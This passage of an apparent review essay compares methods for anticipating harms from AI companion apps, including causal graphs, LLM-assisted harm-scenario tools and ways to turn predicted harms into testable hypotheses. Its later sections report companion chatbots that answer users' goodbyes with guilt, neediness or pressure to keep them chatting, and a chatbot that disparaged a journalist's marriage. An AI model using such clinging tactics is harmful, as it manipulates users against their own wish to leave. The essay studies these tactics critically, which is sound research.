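The list of traits can help an analyst notice details that other methods miss, such as the notifications left unexamined in the STPA of the companion app. Knox and colleagues give frequent anxious messages as an example of high attachment anxiety, so an analyst using their list would probably examine a notification saying that the character misses the user.

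### The comparison behind each harm

Philosophers call the idea of harm behind the graph the *counterfactual comparative account*. Whether something counts as a harm depends on the alternative chosen for comparison. Suppose a user's well-being on a ten-point scale is 4 with the companion app, would be 3 without it, and would be 6 with a better-designed app:

- compared with no app: 4 − 3 = +1, a benefit
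- compared with the better app: 4 − 6 = −2, a harm

Knox and colleagues need only one viable comparison to establish a harm. For AI companion relationships with no natural endpoint, they are unsure that human relationships are any better in this respect, since those end through death, distance or conflict, often with great suffering. They instead compare such a companion with a better-designed one, which might become more independent over time or reach the end of its story. Some Tamagotchi virtual pets already did something similar, departing after their owners had cared for them successfully.

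Comparing the companion app with a better design avoids a problem that arises when it is compared with having no companion app. Without it, the 15-year-old might have used a rival app with the same flaws and injured himself in the same way, so by that comparison he is no worse off. The rival's operator could make the same argument, and it would be absurd to excuse them both.

The drawback is that one can imagine a better version of almost any product. An app that made every user happier would count as harming them all if a better design would have made them even happier. The comparison is useful only if the analyst describes an alternative that the operator could have built.

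The alternative also has to be better in practice, and ending a relationship with a chatbot can hurt users. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by Julian De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts about ChatGPT and the companion app Replika. The study compared posts from the 30 days before and after major updates. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play, which some users experienced as romantic rejection, and the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38%. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder than GPT-4o, and the share of negative posts rose from 20% to 33%. Among posts that expressed attachment-related loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health.

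Reddit users are not typical, and the researchers analysed wording but did not diagnose anyone. Still, OpenAI had announced its update in advance, so a warning alone does not prevent this kind of distress. Giving the companion app's characters an ending could reduce one harm and cause another. Knox and colleagues suggest softening the loss with a positive story about the departure, such as the companion leaving to explore other activities. This might work for a cartoon pet, but a teenager who regards the character as his only friend may feel abandoned.

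### A relationship without a natural end

The graph for this trait has five causes and six effects. The table lists each link with an example of how it might look in the companion app.

| Link | Example in the companion app |
|---|---|
| Digital nature of companions → no natural endpoint | The character never ages, moves away or dies. |
| Commercial incentives → no natural endpoint | A user who leaves brings in no more money from advertisements or subscriptions. |
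| Short product-design cycles → no natural endpoint | The operator tests a new version for a few weeks, so it learns nothing about the third year of a friendship. |
| Designing to maximise first-order agency → no natural endpoint | The app lets the boy keep chatting because he wants to, although he also wishes that he wanted to stop. |
| Lack of established norms → no natural endpoint | No accepted guideline asks designers to help users leave. |
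| No natural endpoint → reduced autonomy | The boy returns every night because he feels responsible for the character. |
| No natural endpoint → less contact with the physical world | He gives up football. |
| No natural endpoint → less human social influence | His friends' opinions and habits affect him less. |
| No natural endpoint → worse human relationships | He stops confiding in his brother. |
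| No natural endpoint → reduced emotional well-being | He feels guilty whenever he stays away. |
| No natural endpoint → reduced resources | He spends his pocket money on the subscription. |

Knox and colleagues cite a real example of the guilt in the table, a Replika user who found it a burden to be the only one who could end the relationship.

The table is more useful to the operator than the checklist label "Overreliance and unsafe use" because it identifies a product feature and a possible reason for it. The operator could test characters whose stories end, or track users for longer before releasing a new version.

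### What an arrow claims

Each trait has 19 possible links, one for each of the eight possible causes and eleven possible effects. An arrow from a cause to a trait is the claim that the cause makes companions more likely to have the trait, or to have it more strongly. An arrow from a trait to an effect is the claim that companions with the trait leave people worse off in that respect than companions without it.

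Each claim can be true or false independently of the others. Even if two linked claims are both true, removing the initial cause may not prevent the harm. For example, short design cycles may encourage endless companions, which may damage friendships. But if the operator spent two years testing each version, it might still keep the companions endless for commercial reasons.

Missing arrows are harder to interpret. The graph for endless relationships omits 8 of its 19 possible links, including the one to death. Knox and colleagues may have rejected that link, doubted it or never considered it. If a researcher later found that endless relationships contributed to suicides, readers could not tell whether the graph had been wrong or merely incomplete.

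The researchers connect the four traits they analyse in detail to effects in 24 of 44 possible cases, or 55%. They expect all four traits to reduce emotional well-being, for example. Because they predict so many of the possible links, a later study that confirmed one of these broad links would be weak evidence of foresight. Confirming a specific detail, such as guilt about leaving a companion alone, would be better evidence.

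The graph also has no arrows between effects, although according to the accompanying text, the other effects of endless relationships will probably reduce emotional well-being in turn. An operator who saw only the direct arrow to emotional well-being might try to cheer users up in the app, when arranging for them to see their friends would help more. Arrows between causes are missing as well. Commercial pressure can shorten design cycles and also lead a company to train for engagement, so treating these as three separate causes may exaggerate the number of independent problems.

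The graph also doesn't show feedback from effects to causes. As the boy loses his friends, he spends more time in the app. The product team sees the minutes rise and rewards long conversations even more. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that AI regulation often fails because it ignores such loops and how companies adapt to rules. For example, if a regulator banned notifications saying that a character misses the user, the operator could have the character say so at the start of the next chat instead. The argument is about regulation in general and overstates how predictable other regulated industries are, but it fits a product that its operator can change overnight.

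All the arrows to effects point towards harm, even where some users may benefit. Knox and colleagues describe corresponding benefits for five of the eleven effects: emotional well-being, autonomy, human relationships, social belonging and resources. A companion that never leaves might isolate one teenager and give another enough confidence to make friends. Two traits may also do more harm together than separately, for instance if a companion that never leaves is also jealous. The graph doesn't show how large or how probable an effect is, so the operator can't use it to judge whether the arrow to lost pocket money deserves as much attention as the arrow to lost friendships.

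### Causal maps, bow ties and structural models

Older diagrams address some of these gaps. In *causal mapping*, a group brainstorms events related to an issue, clusters them, draws arrows to show which events influence which, and then searches the map for central events and loops. Koessler and Schuett give the example of a project to connect renewable energy to a local grid, where missed deadlines, rising energy prices and tenants who don't sign up could increase costs. Another map they cite contains a loop in which ineffective regulation of AI reduces support for new regulation.

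A causal map of the companion app could therefore include the loop from lost friends to longer chats. But unlike the trait graph, a causal map has no fixed lists of causes and effects, so two groups could produce maps that are hard to compare. Ordinary causal maps also lack probabilities.

A *bow-tie diagram* looks more like the trait graph. The analyst puts an undesired event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, and adds safeguards along the lines that connect them. For the companion app, the central event might be that a character begs a user not to log off. One cause is training that rewards long conversations, which the operator could prevent by no longer rewarding time spent in the app. One consequence is lost sleep, which the operator could limit by closing minors' chats at midnight.

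The safeguards make a bow tie more practical than a trait graph for an operator who already knows what to prevent. But as Koessler and Schuett point out, a bow tie treats causes and consequences as simple chains, and often only records what people already know. The central event also has to occur at a particular moment, so "the relationship never ends" is difficult to put in the middle of a bow tie.

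None of these diagrams can show how much a change to the product would help. A *structural causal model* can, if its assumptions are right. It gives each variable an equation that calculates it from its direct causes and from chance. Suppose that a teenager's weekly hours with friends depend on two things. E is 1 if his character's story is endless and 0 if it concludes, and L is 1 if he was already lonely before installing the app and 0 otherwise. Leaving out chance, the equation might be:

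hours with friends = 10 − 2E − 4L

Suppose also that half of the teenagers were already lonely, and that 80% of the lonely ones choose endless characters, compared with 20% of the others. Then 80% of the teenagers with endless characters were already lonely, compared with 20% of those whose characters' stories conclude. Their average hours with friends are:

- endless characters: 10 − 2 − (0.8 × 4) = 4.8
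- characters whose stories conclude: 10 − (0.2 × 4) = 9.2

Giving every character an ending would restore only 2 of the 4.4 hours that separate the two groups, because the other 2.4 come from loneliness that the app didn't cause. An operator who compared the groups might wrongly expect the change to restore all 4.4.

The trait graph can't represent the teenagers' earlier loneliness because it includes a trait's causes and effects, but not other possible causes of those effects. According to Boles, De Freitas suspected that the grieving Reddit users' distress came partly from the design of the apps and partly from individual differences, such as having fewer friends offline.

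| Diagram | What is in the middle | Can it include loops? | Does it show safeguards? | Can it estimate the effect of a change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait-cause-effect graph | A lasting trait of the system | No | No | No |
| Causal map | Whatever has the most connections | Yes | If the group adds them | No |
| Bow-tie diagram | One undesired event | No | Yes | No |
| Structural causal model | Nothing in particular | With separate variables for each period | As variables | Yes, if the assumptions hold |

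Paz recommends structural causal models for designing policy, along with simulations of how people and companies might respond. But these models need equations, and the numbers in the example are invented. To model real companion apps, an analyst would need data on users from before and after they started using them, which operators rarely share. Without that data, a trait graph may be the more honest choice because it doesn't make guesses look like measurements.

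### Which links were predictions?

By the time Knox and colleagues published their graph, people had already reported many of the harms in it. Each of the four main traits came with at least one real example:

- Replika users had described guilt about ending the relationship.
- In Japan, owners of Sony's AIBO robot dogs held mourning ceremonies after repair services stopped. *The New York Times* reported on this in 2015.
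- In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist that he wasn't happily married because he wasn't in love with it.
- In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, looked for a lawyer to represent a chatbot that had reportedly expressed fear of being turned off.

The paper also mentions users who mourned GPT-4o when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT's main interface in August 2025, three months before the graph appeared. The study of Reddit posts came out in September 2026, but it can't show that the graph predicted this harm, because the events it measured happened before the graph appeared.

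Some of the links may have been predictions when the researchers first thought of them. Knox told Sony AI that they often had no concrete examples at the start, and that real incidents appeared during the year of writing. This is plausible, given how quickly people took up AI companions in that period. But an evaluator would need dated drafts, or the slides of the early talk that led to the paper, to check which links came before the incidents. The interview's first example isn't evidence of prediction, because the man who tried to kill Queen Elizabeth II after long conversations with a chatbot was arrested in 2021.

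The less familiar harms in the graph have a better chance of counting as predictions. Knox and colleagues warn of an "empathic shutdown problem", in which people refuse to switch off a dangerous AI companion because they care about it. They also give an example from fiction of extortion with a copied companion. If either happens, they will have described it in advance. But they give no dates or numbers, so neither warning could be shown to be wrong.

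A closer test of the graph may come if Character.AI closes. Users' grief is now too expected to be much of a prediction, but the graph also links the loss of a companion to lost time and money, as users try to move it to another service or campaign to save it. Before a closure, a researcher could estimate what share of subscribers would pay to rebuild their character elsewhere within three months, then survey them afterwards to check.

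### One team and one kind of product

The method's main strength is that each arrow can be tested in an experiment, and researchers have begun to test a few. Designers can also change each trait. Knox told Sony AI that traits are "points of intervention", and some of the paper's advice is based on them, such as publishing a plan at launch for ending the service and having companions respond warmly when users spend time with friends.

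The shared list of causes can also help identify changes beyond a single product. Commercial incentives and the lack of norms are causes of all four main traits. If those arrows are right, an industry standard could reduce several harms at once, whereas an operator who rewrote its notifications would affect only one trait. But the arrows from causes are very uncertain, because the evidence for them is mostly plausible argument, and companies seldom let outsiders observe how they decide what to build.

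So far, only one team has tried the method, and on only one kind of product. The list of causes would need changes for a credit-scoring system, because users have no relationship with such a system and so a lack of norms for that relationship could not cause harm. STPA and impact assessments are much easier to apply to different kinds of systems.

Nobody has measured whether other analysts would draw the same arrows. An easy test would be to give two teams a description of the same trait and the 19 possible links, and have each team decide independently which links to include. Suppose each team drew 11 arrows, and they agreed about 15 of the links (79%) and disagreed about the other 4. They would agree on about 51% by chance, so Cohen's kappa would be 0.57, which is moderate agreement.

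*AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026) reports on a November 2025 workshop at Stanford that brought together researchers, civil society groups and staff from companies including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI. A group like this would be suited to drawing trait-cause-effect graphs. If it split into teams that drew the graphs separately, the arrows the teams disagreed about would be good candidates for the first experiments.

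## Harm scenarios written by participants and language models

A start-up with 80 employees could pay strangers, or ask a language model, to write down how its app might hurt people. This would be easier than assembling researchers, campaigners and rival companies to draw causal graphs, which a company of that size is unlikely to do. Most tools for writing these scenarios follow the same steps. Someone describes how the system will be used, lists the people it affects and varies how it fails. People or a model then write a harm for each combination, and an analyst sorts and ranks the results.

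For the companion app's message filter, the recipe might give these answers:

| Who is affected | The filter misses a real hint of suicide | The filter shows a crisis number during a harmless film scene |
|---|---|---|
| A 15-year-old user | He gets no offer of help and injures himself. | He learns to avoid the words that trigger the filter. |
| His brother | He blames himself for not noticing. | He sees the message and tells their parents, and the boys stop speaking. |
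| The operator | The family sues. | Annoyed users move to an app without a filter. |

An analyst who worried only about missed hints would leave the right-hand column empty. That column includes a cause of future missed hints, because a boy who has learned to avoid certain words will be harder to notice when he is in danger.

### Crowd workers and GPT-3

In *AHA!*, Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) filled grids of this kind for five uses of AI: hiring, lending, diagnosing disease, moderating posts and monitoring employees' messages. GPT-3, an early large language model, suggested most of the people affected. The researchers combined each of them with 16 variations of failure, such as a one-off false alarm or repeated misses. They turned each combination into a short story addressed to the reader that ended with "you may be harmed because". Ninety-eight crowd workers and GPT-3 completed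 the stories, producing 4,113 answers.

The researchers judged only 7% of the answers meaningless. Crowd workers wrote 63% of those, even though the researchers had already flagged about 40% of the crowd's responses and asked for new ones.

Neither the crowd nor GPT-3 clearly named a wider variety of harms. For hiring, the crowd named an average of 11.1 kinds of harm per stakeholder, GPT-3 named 10.9, and the two together named 13.6. But the combined list had twice as many answers, and doubling the number of crowd workers would also have added some new harms. A better reason to use both is that they tended to write about different harms. GPT-3 wrote more about poor service and lost opportunities, and the crowd wrote more about legal trouble, reputations and stereotypes.

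The wording of the stories also affected the answers. When a story mentioned financial strain, both people and the model wrote about money more often, so a harm's frequency in the results is weak evidence of its importance. Changing a single error to repeated errors made no significant difference for any of the five uses. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that their wording was too subtle. The difference between single and repeated errors matters for a companion app, whose worst effects may build up over months.

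Nine specialists in responsible AI reviewed the results and found harms they believed they would have missed. They also pointed out that the tool replaces imagining harms with reviewing them, which is demanding work. Zhang, Skoric and Sileno later built an open pipeline for parts of the European assessment (*Automating Fundamental Right Impact Assessment*, 2024), partly because the AHA! paper explained little about how its tool worked.

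### Tools for developers

*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) adds a similar tool to the software that developers use to write prompts. The tool shows reports of related incidents and an editable tree of possible uses, stakeholders and harms. In a study, 42 employees of one technology company listed harms for an email summariser, practised with a tool on another product, and then listed harms for an article summariser without help. Those who had practised with Farsight named 2.4 more harms than before, while those who had used an existing written guide named slightly fewer.

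At first, most participants asked how the model might fail. After using Farsight, more of them asked who would use the product, who else it might affect, and what further harm could follow. They disagreed about some of the tool's suggestions, such as the claim that students without a maths tutoring app "may feel left behind". Several participants thought an app could not harm people who don't use it. They would probably also have rejected the idea that the companion app could harm teenagers who never installed it.

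According to seven raters, Farsight did not lead people to name harms that were more likely or more severe. But the raters' agreement was barely better than chance, with an average kappa of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

In *ExploreGen*, Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024) focused on the first step, listing uses. They asked GPT-4 for uses of facial recognition in 46 areas of life, discarded those it considered unrealistic, and had it assign the rest to the risk classes of the EU's AI Act. The list covered 96% of the uses that the researchers found in a literature review, and compliance experts judged 94.5% of the risk classes correct. GPT-4 may have learned from the same literature, so it may have recalled those uses more than anticipated them. About 12% of the uses on its list, such as identifying illegal loggers,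 did not appear in a search of three million papers.

RiskRAG, a later tool, also generates risks automatically. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) criticised this line of tools for serving individuals, although companies usually assess products in teams.

### Teams with and without a model

Govers and colleagues ran ten workshops with 54 participants. Some teams discussed a companion chatbot for emotional support, and others discussed a system for allocating kidneys. Half the conditions included an assistant based on GPT-4.1, which gave hints, grouped ideas and found related incidents when the team asked.

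For the companion chatbot, teams with the assistant produced 48% more ideas, but this figure includes benefits and safeguards:

| Companion chatbot | With the assistant | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | +134% |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | +20% |
| Safeguards | 78 | 54 | +44% |
| Total | 242 | 163 | +48% |

The assistant thus helped the teams much more with identifying the chatbot's benefits than with finding its dangers. For the kidney system, the teams listed 46 risks with the assistant and 42 without it. There were only a few teams, so one group that listed unusually many risks could account for much of this small difference.

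Raters with jobs in law or AI engineering found the chatbot risks written by assisted teams slightly more plausible (3.86 against 3.56 out of 5) and more severe, but no more original. Govers and colleagues also noticed that the risks people wrote themselves were more often about society and the long term, while the model mostly suggested risks from the technical limitations of language models. The human-written risks may therefore be the most worth keeping for a companion app.

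Participants who had the assistant felt less anxious about the chatbot and more comfortable recommending it to a friend or relative, although the product was the same. Some of this comfort may be justified, since they had also thought of more safeguards. But nobody had built those safeguards, and a team that feels reassured may stop looking for risks too early. One participant observed that team members became "less critical of what the tool said" when time was short.

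### ECHO: from biases to harms

In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) tried to connect harms to decisions made during development. The inputs were a field of use, a list of biases and a list of harms. The biases were unrepresentative data, a poor proxy for what the model should measure, an overly simple model, an unbalanced test set, and use in a setting the model was not designed for. GPT-4 suggested stakeholders and drafted a scenario for each bias, and the researchers refined both.

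The researchers tested the method on disease diagnosis and hiring. After a one-hour lecture, 251 students each read two scenarios and chose up to two harms per scenario from a list based on Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy. ChatGPT-4 answered the same questions. The final grid included every harm that at least half the respondents chose. If no harm reached that threshold, the researchers kept the ones chosen most often.

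Many of the answers were unsurprising. When an overly simple model diagnosed patients, 80% of respondents chose damage to health. When a company had tested its hiring software on unbalanced data, 72% chose lost opportunities for applicants.

Tantalaki and colleagues tested whether different biases led people to expect different harms, with a separate test for each of eight combinations of field and stakeholder. Only the test for marginalised groups of patients fell below the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.001), and four others fell between 0.05 and 0.10. Chance alone would put, on average, fewer than one of the eight tests below 0.10, so the type of bias probably affected the answers. But the tests are unreliable because each scenario had only about 16 respondents, who rarely chose some of the harms. The researchers treat the weaker links as tentative.

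Multiple choice makes answers easy to count, but it also forces people into categories that don't fit. For the hospital, the most common choice under four of the five biases was "diminished health and well-being". Because a hospital has no health of its own, Tantalaki and colleagues interpret this as damage to its reputation, which was not on the list. They had also removed the category of harms to society as a whole, because these are hard to trace to one development decision. Unless someone restored that category, ECHO could not capture a companion app's effect on a whole town, such as teenagers no longer confiding in one another.

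The researchers pooled the students' answers with the model's, so the results can't show whether people or the model did better. The results show only which harms respondents associate with a bias. A developer could use these associations to decide what to investigate, but would need other evidence before concluding that the bias causes the harm.

### RiskLens: from past incidents to new products

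Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, start with harms that have already happened elsewhere. They collected 10,443 AI products from Product Hunt, a website where companies announce launches, and 2,034 incidents from a public database. GPT-4o described every product and incident using the same eight features, including the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. The program then scores how relevant an incident is to a product:

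relevance = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β₉s + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident share a feature and 0 if they don't. The term s measures how similar their descriptions are, the βs are weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. GPT-4o rated 50,000 pairs for relevance, and the researchers set the weights by training the program on 40,000 of them. A user sees the five highest-scoring incidents, each with an imagined scenario for the new product, risk ratings and suggested safeguards.

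For a digital wallet, RiskLens recommended an incident in which Character.AI users could see other people's private conversations. A simpler program that only compared descriptions recommended a dispute over Adobe's training data. GPT-4o rated the RiskLens recommendation more relevant in 86.2% of 246 such comparisons.

This is a weak test because GPT-4o, which judged the pairs, had also supplied RiskLens's features and the ratings it was trained on. One of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them. That is reassuring, but a member of the research team is not an independent judge.

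Twenty-one people with AI experience then used RiskLens to assess a product. They drew their approach to risk assessment before and after using it, and rated the revised plan higher on all 11 measures, including clarity and completeness. The study had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from RiskLens rather than from spending more time on the problem.

Their comments led Tang and colleagues to add 13 features, including vulnerable groups, existing safeguards and the country's laws. The expanded program won 91.4% of comparisons with the simpler one, up from 86.2%. But the researchers had also changed the judge's criteria, so the rise doesn't show that the recommendations improved.

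The new weights look wrong for a companion app. A shared deployment setting, such as both products being phone apps, has a weight of 0.839, while harm to the same vulnerable group has a weight of 0.193. If two incidents were otherwise equally similar to the companion app, one that involved another phone app would rank above one that hurt other teenagers. If the operator read only the top five incidents, it could miss the more useful warning.

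### Language models as hazard analysts

A language model can also draft an STPA. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o to help analyse a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. They found that the model could go through all the losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars. The model then merged the hazards into 50 under human supervision.

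Some of these were useful. For example, the chatbot might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions, which the researchers say they would not have anticipated without a systematic analysis. Others didn't meet the STPA handbook's standards. The lack of a central monitoring dashboard is a missing safeguard, so it should be listed as a cause. The hazard that the system "does not support user customization" mostly restates the loss it is linked to, "lack of personalization". Even after merging, the list was at least five times as long as the handbook recommends.

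In this position paper, Hong and colleagues did not have outside experts score the model's output, so they do not report what share of its hazards experts would accept or how many hazards it missed. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues tested their software on real analyses by engineers and researchers, and report "a high degree of accuracy". If accuracy means agreement with the existing analyses, a model would score lower for finding a hazard that the engineers had overlooked.

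*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) proposes hazard analysis in which the language model checks its own work. Such checks could catch a hazard with no matching loss, or an empty cell in the table of unsafe control actions. They are less likely to catch a harm the model omitted because of a gap in its knowledge, since the same gap would affect the check.

### Plausible harms and actual harms

The studies used different judges, but all of them measured opinions about the output:

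| Study | Who judged | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | The researchers | Whether an answer described a sensible, relevant harm |
| Wang and colleagues | Seven specialists in responsible AI | Likelihood and severity |
| Herdel and colleagues | 25 developers and compliance experts | Realism of uses, accuracy of legal risk classes |
| Govers and colleagues | People working in law or AI engineering | Plausibility, probability, severity and originality |
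| Tantalaki and colleagues | Students and ChatGPT-4 | Which harms a bias might cause |
| Tang and colleagues | GPT-4o, with a sample checked by a researcher | Relevance of past incidents |

*Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* rates model-written descriptions of harm for coherence, structure, relevance and plausibility. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) examines the quality of such descriptions and the categories of harm they cover.

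None of these studies checked whether the predicted harms later occurred. RiskLens came closest, with a test on 150 products from the 20 months after its training data ended. GPT-4o preferred its recommendations for 85.3% of them. This shows only that RiskLens could still find incidents that GPT-4o rated as relevant, because Tang and colleagues did not track whether the products later had similar incidents.

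Plausibility is a poor substitute for such a check. Familiar harms sound plausible, so a list of harms reported last year would score well. Detail can also mislead raters. They may find "a boy loses sleep because his character begs him to stay" more convincing than "a boy loses sleep", but it can't be more probable, since every case of the first is also a case of the second.

The judges were also rarely the people at risk. Everyone in the companion chatbot workshops was at least 22 and had a university degree, so no teenager could challenge or add to the listed risks. ECHO's students imagined being patients, developers and hospitals. Only 15% of the AHA! crowd workers who answered a question about past harm said that an AI system had ever harmed them. So these studies can't show how well people or models agree with the groups most affected.

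Enough time has passed to compare AHA!'s answers with events. The crowd workers wrote theirs between June and August 2022, so reports of later incidents can't have influenced them. But one typical answer about hiring was "your salary might be lower than it should be". It doesn't specify a group of applicants, an amount or a period, so an evaluator would have to make it more precise before looking for evidence.

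## Turning a predicted harm into a test

A complete testable hypothesis about harm has six parts. For a companion chatbot whose characters beg users to stay, they could be:

- a population: adults who have just installed the app
- an exposure: their character begs them to stay whenever they say goodbye
- a comparison: similar adults whose character lets them go
- an outcome measure: hours per week with friends, from a daily survey
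- a time span: six months
- a size of effect that would count against the prediction: a loss of less than one hour a week

The last part is easy to leave out, and without it almost any difference can be taken as confirmation. Suppose a study estimates the lost hours with a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true values that fit the data. An interval from 1.2 to 2.4 hours supports the prediction, while one from 0.1 to 0.7 hours counts against it, even though the app does some harm. An interval from −0.5 to 2.5 hours is inconclusive because it includes both a small benefit and a large loss. A newspaper would be wrong to report that result as "no effect found", because the study was too small to tell.

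### Five entries rewritten

The table completes one entry from each method's treatment of the companion app. The numbers are invented, apart from the 90% and the three months in the impact assessment. A standard deviation (SD) measures how far people's scores typically lie from the average.

| Original entry | Rewritten as a test | Parts added |
|---|---|---|
| STPA: The model does not step out of role when a user hints at wanting to die. | Of adults who hint at wanting to die, the share who say in a survey that they told another person within 24 hours will be at least 10 percentage points lower if the character stays in role than if it offers help. | 3: outcome measure, time span, size |
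| Taxonomy: A user becomes dependent on a character. | After six months, new adult users with unlimited access will score at least 0.2 SD higher on a scale of emotional dependence than those limited to 15 minutes a day. | All 6 |
| Impact assessment: Of the minors who chat past midnight most nights and then delete the app, 90% will sleep normally again within three months. | After three months, at least 90% of these minors will average eight hours' sleep on school nights, compared with fewer than half of those who keep the app. | 2: comparison, outcome measure |
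| Trait graph: No natural endpoint → worse human relationships. | Over six months, adults whose character's story never ends will spend at least one hour a week less with friends than adults whose character's story concludes. | 4: population, outcome measure, time span, size |
| Scenario tool: A crisis number interrupts a 15-year-old's film scene, and he learns to avoid the words that trigger the filter. | In the month after such an interruption, 15-year-olds will use those words at least 20% less often than 15-year-olds who wrote similar scenes without one. | 3: comparison, time span, size |

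The impact assessment needed the fewest additions only because the operator chose to answer with a number. The operator's other answer, "some minors may become dependent", would have needed five additions. STPA did fairly well because an unsafe control action includes a context and implies a safer alternative. The trait graph has a comparison because its definition of harm requires one.

Each addition also changes the claim being tested. If heavy users turned out to be no more dependent after six months, the failed prediction would be the evaluator's, because the taxonomy included neither the six months nor the 0.2 SD. Whoever makes a prediction should therefore specify these details before anyone has seen the data.

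### What 791 measures leave out

Analysts can choose from many existing outcome measures, but few of them measure harm. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collects 791 measures from 257 computing papers that claimed to assess whether AI systems follow ethical principles. For each measure, it records which part of the system is examined, which attribute is captured, which hazard a bad value would signal and which harm could follow. It also records whether the source paper gave a criterion, meaning a value that separates acceptable from unacceptable results.

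In lending, for example, the attribute is how the system distributes approvals, the hazard is that one group systematically gets fewer, and the harm is the loans that its members miss out on. One measure is the disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by the advantaged group's, and a common criterion is that this ratio should be at least 80%.

Fairness accounts for 46% of the measures, transparency for 21%, privacy for 14% and trust for 11%. The other seven principles, including dignity and autonomy, share about a tenth. Some 57% of the measures examine the model and 43% its output, while only 25% examine how people interact with the output (a measure can count in more than one group). By type of harm, the measures divide as follows:

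| Harm | Measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | 231 | 29% |
| Social system | 205 | 26% |
| Allocative | 198 | 25% |
| Representational | 104 | 13% |
| Quality of service | 53 | 7% |

Interpersonal harm comes first, but its measures are less promising for a companion app than that ranking suggests. Of the 231, 107 concern privacy, and many of the others assess whether users trust a system too much or feel in control of it. The measures of social system harm cover only poor understanding of AI systems and environmental damage, so none would detect that teenagers in a town had stopped confiding in one another.

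Only 213 of the measures (27%) came with an explicit criterion. The researchers found no case of anyone tracing a measurement of a single component to a harm users later experienced. They also found almost nothing that tracked a harm over time, apart from a few papers on energy use and emissions. A developer could therefore report excellent scores on dozens of measures without testing any of the five hypotheses in the table.

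These counts depend on the judgement of two researchers, who coded the first 100 measures independently and the rest together, with one of them handling most entries. The search ended in February 2024, before most research on AI companions. Several studies since then have measured what happens to users, and they are relevant to three links in the trait-cause-effect graph.

### Goodbyes that keep people talking

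Knox and colleagues link commercial incentives and training for engagement to AI companions that cling to their users, and they link clinging to lost autonomy and worse human relationships. They already cite the main study of clinging as an example, so its results can't count as something they predicted. The study can still help show whether the links are real.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first audited six companion apps in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a character and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether the character's reply was manipulative. Across five of the apps, they judged 374 of 1,000 replies manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. They found none among 200 replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for mental wellness and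 belongs to a public benefit corporation.

The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. In the experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received a randomly assigned reply. The table compares how common each tactic was in the apps with how long it kept people chatting in the experiment. It omits characters that ignored the goodbye, which the experiment did not test.

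| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time before leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Claims to need the user | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds |
| Acts as if the user can't leave | 13% | 63 seconds |
| Polite goodbye | – | 16 seconds |

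Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer than a polite goodbye did. The hint made people curious enough to stay, and anger led people to send more messages under all five tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. Among 250 people who wrote at least one more message, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. This supports the link to reduced autonomy, though people lost only a minute or so.

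The link from engagement incentives to clinging is much less certain. In the table, the two most common tactics were the least effective, and the hint, which worked best, was only the fourth most common. If operators had tuned their characters to hold people as long as possible, the most effective tactics should be the most common. This argument is rough, because the experiment tested only one wording of each tactic, on people who had just met the character. The clinging may instead come from romantic fiction in the training data, or from users who wrote the characters that way. Flourish's clean record fits the incentive explanation, but a single app with a different purpose, design and audience can't establish it.

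Clinging may even drive users away. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 70 out of 100 for the character that claimed to need the user, compared with 46 for a neutral reply and 43 for the hint. An operator that wanted to keep customers for years would have reason to remove the neediness but keep the hint, which users seem to resent less.

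The experiments don't show whether clinging companions affect human relationships. Nobody measured whether participants saw less of their friends, and a single conversation could hardly have had that effect. To test for it, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use clinging or polite companions for months.

### Heavy use, loneliness and time with people

In the best-known trial of extended chatbot use, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who spent more time chatting ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less social than their starting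 scores would have predicted.

However, the trial did not randomly assign how long people chatted. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonely first and chatted more as a result, and adjusting for loneliness at the start would not correct for this. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain why participants on the whole became slightly less lonely and slightly less social, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. The trial therefore does not show whether heavy use causes harm, although people may cite it as if it did because it was randomised.

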